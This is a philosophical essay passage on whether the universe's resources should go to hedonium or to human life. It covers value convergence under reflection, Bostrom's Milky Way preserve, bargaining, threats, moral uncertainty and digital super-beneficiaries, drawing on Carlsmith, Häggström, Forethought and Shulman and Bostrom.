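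In support of the model, Forethought describes people whose lives are going well in every respect except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. Their well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. This is good reason to think that other goods are worth much less without happiness. But the model counts against hedonium only if happiness is also worth much less without other goods, which the example does not support. A hedonist can agree about these people's well-being and explain it entirely by how they feel.

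Forethought imagines a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake might say this future has lost almost everything. A hedonist might see a future of rich, accomplished lives as a tremendous waste of resources that could have gone into happiness machines. Forethought doesn't use the model to decide between theories of well-being.

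### People who want the bliss

Some people already want what Yudkowsky calls worthless. Carlsmith says that various friends of his endorse repeating the best experience for ever, or living in experience machines, though he admits he moves in unusual circles. If they would still endorse this after reflection, Yudkowsky would see them as no better than paperclip maximisers, while they would think his insistence on novelty and contact with reality would waste most of the universe.

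Yudkowsky could reply that they would change their minds if they thought about it longer, but they could say the same about him. Carlsmith calls the assumption that humans would converge strong, convenient and so far undefended. He compares classical and negative utilitarians, who share the same biology, style of thinking and often even the blogs they read. Given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for universal bliss, while negative utilitarians, who want only to end suffering, might settle for an empty universe.

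Carlsmith points out that if tiny differences in values were always disastrous, nobody could trust even their own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might alter their values slightly. He rejects that conclusion, and thinks a great many people, given control of the future, would create something far better than paperclips. The square-root example suggests a possible reason. People can do well by one another's standards if they care about the same things in different proportions, but not if they leave out something that others think essential.

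That puts hedonists in a difficult position with one another, since pleasure is the only thing they value. In Carlsmith's example, one faction wants to build hedonium-1 and the other hedonium-2. If hedonium-2 contains 90% as much pleasure as hedonium-1 by the first faction's standard, that faction loses a tenth of what it wanted, but it loses everything if hedonium-2 contains none.

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will enforce any moral theory you give it, literally and throughout the universe. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, it makes hedonium, but the result could vary greatly depending on how you define pleasure. According to the neuroscience they cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations that are not pleasant in themselves. If the genie maximised this gloss in humans, it might leave us lying motionless on the ground, enjoying it more than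 anything we have ever done. If pleasure meant any reward signal, the genie might instead make trillions of tiny programs, each setting its own signal to the highest number it could, and a hedonist who wanted the gloss would see no value in them.

Forethought makes a similar point about people who reflect until they are all classical utilitarians. They would still have to agree on what well-being is and which experiences are best. Once they had, finding the physical structures that produce well-being most efficiently would be an engineering problem. If there is no moral truth, Forethought sees no reason why reflection would lead everyone to the same answers, and compares agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

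This is a problem mainly for hedonists who think extrapolation makes hedonium right. Someone who believes goodness is a real property of experience can say that at most one of the factions is correct, although that belief doesn't identify which one.

### Whether people would converge

Nearly everyone already favours health, wealth and freedom. Forethought thinks this agreement is weak evidence about where reflection leads, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. It expects people's views to diverge once technology lets them design lives to fit one theory of the good, much as the lines on Alexander's railway map share a track and then split.

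Some of the agreement may also result from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the federal government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who hold an unusual view often have practical reasons to give it up, and those reasons might disappear in a richer and more tolerant society.

Forethought is also cautious because nobody has reflected for very long. Two people who start in the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres in any direction, but they may be very far apart after each walks a hundred miles. If each takes one-metre steps in random directions, the typical distance between them after *n* steps is √(2*n*) metres, which is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000.

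The calculation assumes that nothing pulls people's values in a particular direction as they reflect. If something did, two people who began to diverge might still end up with the same values. Rawlette's claim that we learn what goodness is by feeling pleasure would provide such a pull, because anyone who felt enough pleasure would be drawn towards hedonism. Forethought thinks views of this kind have some merit but that nobody should be confident in them. It adds that the best experiences may be so alien that no human being could have them and remain the same person. If so, the people deciding what to do with the galaxies could not draw on those experiences.

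Häggström credits Armstrong with observing that the Tall Order allows only one stable endpoint for an agent's goals, while the opposite view, that intelligence can go with almost any goal, allows a vast number. The truth may lie in between, in which case hedonism might be one of a handful of stable endpoints, and someone's extrapolated values would depend on the values she started with. The two sisters would then reach different endpoints because of a difference in their starting values that nobody who knew them would have noticed.

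Philosophers have done more of this reflection than most people, and they have not converged. Häggström, referring to a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, writes that all three parts of the Tall Order are highly contested among philosophers. Muehlhauser and Helm describe ethics as a merry-go-round: every consistent theory implies something repugnant, and the more sophisticated theory that replaces it meets a counterexample too. They take our recoil from worlds of maximised pleasure to suggest that we value other things, but a first reaction is weak evidence of what people would value after long reflection.

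The philosophers' disagreement may not be good evidence about long reflection either. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the task. Better minds might make fewer errors and so settle questions that we haven't. But the sisters disagreed even though neither had made an error, so better minds might still disagree in the same way.

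The strongest evidence that values are predictable comes from everyday life. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that this cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He can infer this from things almost everyone values, such as health. Similarly, an AI could infer that people don't want some catastrophe that has never happened. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, though it draws on studies in neuroscience. The method derives new values from more basic ones that an observer already knows. It is much less useful for predicting what the nurse would think of hedonium, because that depends on how she values pleasure and friendship when each comes without the other, which nothing in her life has tested.

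De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do for a man who wants to smoke only because he falsely believes smoking is harmless. It could serve the desire he has or the one he would have if he knew the facts. Most of us would at least want the AI to tell him the facts, which he could understand in a minute.

The nurse might need a million years of argument and a very different mind before she wanted hedonium. Forethought suspects that most people would reject advice from a self that had changed so much, and compares explaining such a change to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. If an AI told the nurse that her extrapolated self wanted hedonium, she could ask for the arguments. If she understood them and they convinced her, she would have changed her mind in the ordinary way. If she couldn't follow them, she would have to decide whether to trust a procedure whose result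 may have depended on how much weight somebody gave to simplicity, or on whether they included an hour of bliss.

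## How resources might be divided between hedonium and human life

If reflection never brings everyone to the same view of hedonium, people who want it and people who don't will have to divide the universe between them. Strict hedonism itself gives a person no reason to share. On this view, the matter and energy in a human body would yield more pleasure as hedonium, so a builder with enough power should convert people as well as asteroids.

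### Why a maximiser would replace people

In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compares the utilitarian with Clippy, the paperclip maximiser. Each wants to fill the universe with one ideal pattern, and living creatures don't fit it. He calls utilitarianism "omnicidal" in theory, given enough power, and thinks the choice of pattern makes little difference. A builder who wanted only the most efficient form of love and beauty would also find human bodies wasteful.

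Sparing people would leave almost all resources available for hedonium. Eight billion human brains run on about 160 gigawatts, or one part in 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> of the Sun's output. Bodies, farms and a warm planet need more, but a builder could leave the whole solar system alone and give up only one of the galaxy's stars, of which there are at least a hundred billion. A strict maximiser would still use the solar system, because in his theory the only loss from the deaths is the pleasure that the dead would have felt, and the hedonium he made from their resources would more than replace it.

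Carlsmith answers that human values are about more than what to do with matter. In an interview he cites, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society practises something like factory farming. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't slaughter the aliens to get out. Carlsmith thinks this kind of niceness gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own. The aliens' wish not to die is a reason not to kill them, whatever they do with their planet. He stops short of preference utilitarianism, partly because it would also give weight to what sadists want.

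Carlsmith then imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. Liberal neighbours would leave them alone, and would presumably do the same for a hedonist who kept hedonium in a shed. The hedonist would find it harder to leave the neighbours alone. One of them watches bad television while drunk when he would enjoy Mozart more, and either activity produces less pleasure than hedonium would. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences", and anyone who wants to maximise total pleasure has them about everyone's garden.

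Liberals also sometimes cross boundaries. Nobody may torture a child in private, and Carlsmith expects the same rule to cover digital minds on home computers. A neighbour could therefore break into the shed to stop someone making dolorium, the painful counterpart of hedonium, but not merely because the pleasure inside was below the maximum.

Norms that protect people and their property don't settle who gets unowned resources such as the Andromeda galaxy. If a group grew rich honestly and turned nearly all reachable matter into paperclips, Carlsmith would consider it a catastrophic waste but not an attack, because nobody owns the distant galaxies. He compares the contest for them to two countries racing to settle empty land. He also concedes that a future could respect everyone's property and still contain no joy or love.

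The maximiser can reply that boundaries favour whoever existed first. The minds he would make from the Earth cannot complain if nobody makes them, but their pleasure would be as real as the nurse's. This argument persuades only people who think that possible minds have as strong a claim to exist as living people have to go on living. He can also argue that people value boundaries because they prevent ruinous fights between neighbours of roughly equal strength, so even a hedonist should keep them and teach them to his children. Carlsmith agrees that boundaries have such practical benefits. But if those benefits were the whole justification, it would lapse once one party became too strong for anyone to resist, which is when the nurse would most need boundaries. She can accept that respect for others evolved because it was useful and still value it for itself, as she does her friends.

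### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom proposes a compromise in *Superintelligence* for the case in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true and somebody has told a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom suggests converting "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way" into hedonium. This would still devote a hundred billion galaxies to pleasure, while leaving one in which the civilisations of humans and other animals could last for billions of years.

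For a hedonist with linear values, the preserve reduces the value of the outcome by one part in 10<sup>11</sup>, like losing a thousandth of a penny from a fortune of a million pounds. Someone with logarithmic values gives equal value to each doubling of resources. Since 10<sup>11</sup> is about 2<sup>36.5</sup>, she forgoes about 36.5 doublings if she accepts one galaxy instead of all of them.

That loss depends on how much she keeps. Humanity now uses roughly 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars like the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>37</sup> watts, which is nearly 81 doublings more. The preserve therefore gives her 81 of a possible 117 doublings, or 69% of the improvement. If the value she places on additional resources levels off faster than a logarithm, she may lose almost nothing.

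Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a more generous split, with 0.01% of resources for humans and the rest for digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources. Out of a hundred billion galaxies, humans would get ten million. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this split would be about 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian and perhaps more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view. The logarithmic calculation gives 89%, close to the second figure.

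| Share for human life | Score for a linear hedonist | Score on logarithmic values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| One galaxy | 99.999999999% | 69% |
| 0.01%, or ten million galaxies | 99.99% | 89% |
| Everything | Close to 0% | 100% |

The last column counts extinction as no worse than staying at today's energy use, which flatters extinction.

Bostrom thinks that someone who chose the preserve could still be "placing great weight on morality". Häggström disagrees, because whoever decides the fate of the Milky Way affects only the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant. The choice might be between 10<sup>24</sup> beings who thrive there and 10<sup>45</sup> who would be even happier. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, he argues, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than every other wrong committed on Earth. Pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing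 a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Yet Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference and might even be tempted by the argument from fractions.

His objection is correct if the goal is to maximise pleasure. But it treats failing to create happy beings as comparable to killing people, and most people judge the two differently. People also consider the fraction given when they judge giving. Few would say that someone who gives away 99% of her income cares little about the poor, even though the money she keeps could have saved more lives. A hedonistic utilitarian has to reject that way of judging, but Bostrom's proposal already assumes that we won't always do what hedonistic utilitarianism demands.

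### What each side would accept

The fractions matter more if neither side can impose its choice. Suppose hedonists and people with logarithmic values each have an even chance of winning a contest for everything, and the losers get nothing. The contest is worth 50 billion galaxies to the hedonists, so they should prefer any deal that leaves them more than that. To the others it is worth half of 117 doublings, which they could get for certain from about 23,000 stars like the Sun. Any deal that gives human life more than 23,000 such stars but less than 50 billion galaxies is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

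Both sides would gladly accept the preserve. The hedonists should refuse it only if they were more than 99.999999999% sure of winning, and the others only if they put their own chances above 69%. But the range of divisions that both sides would accept is so wide that self-interest hardly narrows down the terms. One galaxy is near the bottom of that range, and people with logarithmic values could hold out for much more.

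Someone who wants as many human-like lives as possible also has linear values. The preserve is more than two thirds of the way from the present to the best future on a logarithmic scale, but only one hundred-billionth of the way on her linear scale, which is almost the same as losing everything. She would do much better to insist on an even chance of winning than to accept the preserve. She and the hedonists can avoid the losses of a fight by dividing the galaxies according to their relative strength, but one side can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it.

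Forethought expects this problem whenever two views are both linear, unless there is a "hybrid good" that serves both at once, such as beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose each side has enough resources to make 50 units of what it values. If they pool their resources to make beings that each side values 90% as much per unit as its own favourite design, each side gets 90. But if they spend the pool on happy humans, whose brains yield only a thousandth as much pleasure per joule as hedonium, the hedonists get 0.1 instead of 50. The more pleasure hedonium yields per joule compared with human life, the less room there is for this sort of cooperation.

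Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. In Forethought's example, two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Similarly, supporters of hedonium-1 would probably get a better deal from the nurse than from supporters of hedonium-2, because she is content with little and the other hedonists want every galaxy.

### Buying galaxies, and threats

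If people disagree about what resources are worth, hedonists might acquire most of the universe by trade. Forethought compares such a buyer to a collector of Roman coins that show Julius Caesar. He can end up with most of them while owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because other people would rather have his money. Hedonists could similarly trade resources that are near the Sun or usable soon for remote galaxies. Very advanced AI might help by finding such trades and enforcing the contracts.

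The share of resources that goes to hedonium could depend on when they are divided. While people are poor by cosmic standards, a secure and comfortable life might be most of what they want. Once they have it, they may be left with desires that never run out. Forethought mentions owning galaxies for their own sake, building ever more shrines to oneself, and living as thousands of blissful copies. A hedonist who waits until everyone is rich may have to bid against other people with linear desires. A majority that doesn't care for hedonium could also ban it. If only a few people hold power, there may be no hedonists among them.

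Threats are a more serious problem, because a bargainer can gain by promising to do harm. In Forethought's example, Alice extracts concessions from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals, whose welfare matters to him but not to her. Bob may be worse off than if he had never met her, even if she never harms an animal. Threats to make dolorium would work on a hedonist in the same way. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose the most.

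If somebody carries out a threat, a small amount of dolorium can outweigh a large amount of hedonium. Suppose 99% of resources go to hedonium and 1% to dolorium. If pleasure and pain count equally and take equal resources to produce, the net value is 98% of the maximum, but if pain counts a hundred times as much, the net value is slightly below zero. A ceiling on value doesn't solve this problem if good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, because a future rich enough to reach both limits would have a net value of zero, however small the share that went to pain.

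Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth. Little has been written publicly about them, partly because people worry that explaining threats will encourage them. Forethought still argues for trying hard to prevent them, even at some sacrifice. The nurse and the hedonist should agree on this. Shulman and Bostrom likewise want any general settlement to limit the efficient production of suffering, which human life can flourish without.

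### Dividing resources under moral uncertainty

A single person can face the same conflict. After her talks with the hedonist, the nurse might think there is a 1% chance that he is right. A common rule for such cases is to multiply an option's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is right, then add the results.

Applied to Häggström's figures, the rule favours hedonium. Suppose that on the nurse's own theory the preserve is worth 10<sup>24</sup>, one unit for each being, and hedonium is worth nothing. Keeping the preserve then scores about 10<sup>24</sup>, while converting it scores 1% of 10<sup>45</sup>, or 10<sup>43</sup>. Even if she thought the hedonist had only one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of being right, converting it would score ten times as much as keeping it. A theory with linear value can dominate the sum even when she is almost certain that it is false, because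 the values it assigns are so large.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss this kind of uncertainty about the value of creating new beings. Some ways of handling it imply that we should spend everything on the beings who benefit most, even if we doubt that this is the best use of resources. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans, even if we suspect that spending everything on the new beings would be better.

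The sum gave that result because it counted a unit of value on the nurse's theory as equal to a unit on the hedonist's, although neither theory implies this. One alternative is to score the options on each theory from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, as the percentages in the table already do. With 50% confidence in each theory, the preserve scores 0.84, while giving everything to either side scores 0.5.

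On this method, however, one galaxy is much too small a preserve. If *p* is her confidence in linear hedonism and the rest of her confidence is in logarithmic values, the best share for human life is

(1 − *p*) / (81 × *p*)

or everything, if the formula gives more than 1. (The 81 here is the natural logarithm of the energy within reach divided by what humanity now uses.) At 50% confidence the share is about 1.2%, which is more than a billion galaxies, and this split scores 0.97. At 90% it is still more than a hundred million galaxies, while at 1% she should keep everything. A single galaxy would be the right share only if she were about 99.9999999% sure of hedonism.

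A hedonist will object that the method ignores how much pleasure is at stake, which is the most important fact. Shulman and Bostrom raise a related worry that if every agent's preferences get equal weight, a digital thermostat might count for as much as a complex mind. Similarly, a theory on which hardly anything matters would count for as much as one on which a galaxy matters enormously. There is no agreed way to compare the stakes across theories, so the nurse's doubts give her a reason to make some room for the other side but no way to work out how much.

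### Minds with stronger claims than ours

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. They consider Nozick's older term, "utility monster", potentially offensive. The digital minds in their paper could be super-beneficiaries without being hedonium. Such a mind could think thousands of times faster than a human and enjoy things without growing bored. It could also have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for somebody to press a certain red button at least once.

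Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could have deeper friendships than ours, know more and achieve more. Someone who rejects hedonium because it has no friends or knowledge therefore still faces the problem of replacement. If digital minds can produce those goods with fewer resources than humans can, a maximiser of those goods also has reason to replace humans.

Conflict could arise even if nobody were a maximiser. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a government paid everyone the same basic income, and digital minds multiplied quickly, each payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If it gave equal weight to everyone's benefits instead, most of the money would go to digital minds, because the same sum would buy a year of life for a digital mind but only a day for a human.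 Voting raises the same difficulty, since digital minds could become an overwhelming majority.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the original paper seems to conflate having super-beneficiaries with having a very large population. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route to super-beneficiaries it describes is digital minds greatly outnumbering us. A billion minds with the same capacity for well-being as ours would not include one super-beneficiary. The distinction doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being either way. But someone who compares claims one individual at a time might give up resources to a single mind with an extraordinary amount to gain, and not to a crowd of minds that each have no more at stake than she does. If hedonium consists of countless small processes,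 it resembles the crowd, provided that those processes count as individuals.

Whether the super-beneficiaries exist yet also matters. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, we should not create super-beneficiaries if doing so would harm existing people. Few accept the view in its strict form, because it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Once super-beneficiaries exist, the view no longer protects us, because they are people whom we could make happier. A simple utilitarian would then have us give them everything and die out as soon as we stopped being useful.

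### Keeping the agreement

An agreement that both sides welcome at the start may not last. Once the hedonists have converted every other galaxy, they have received their full share, and Häggström's argument then gives them a reason to take the Milky Way as well. The people or machines that look after the finished hedonium might break the agreement, although the hedonium itself would not, since it has no plans.

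Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the settlement and will design their successors to want the same. This raises the question of whether it is acceptable to build minds to consent to an arrangement that favours us. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's genes to make it obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default to leave alone. Such a mind might also lack the buried, conflicting wishes that an engineered child could have.

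Shulman and Bostrom would test any special rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how many each person could have, or require a deposit to cover the cost of raising them. Limits on copying digital minds might then be fair too. They also compare humanity's privileged share to the support that societies give to expensive minorities, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

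People could break the agreement as well. After a few million years the nurse's descendants might fill the Milky Way and want a second galaxy, and by then every other galaxy would be hedonium. To take one, they would have to end an enormous amount of bliss, whereas taking a galaxy of bare rock would have harmed nobody. Someone who respects boundaries would have to decide whether the hedonium contained anybody whose boundaries they would be crossing.
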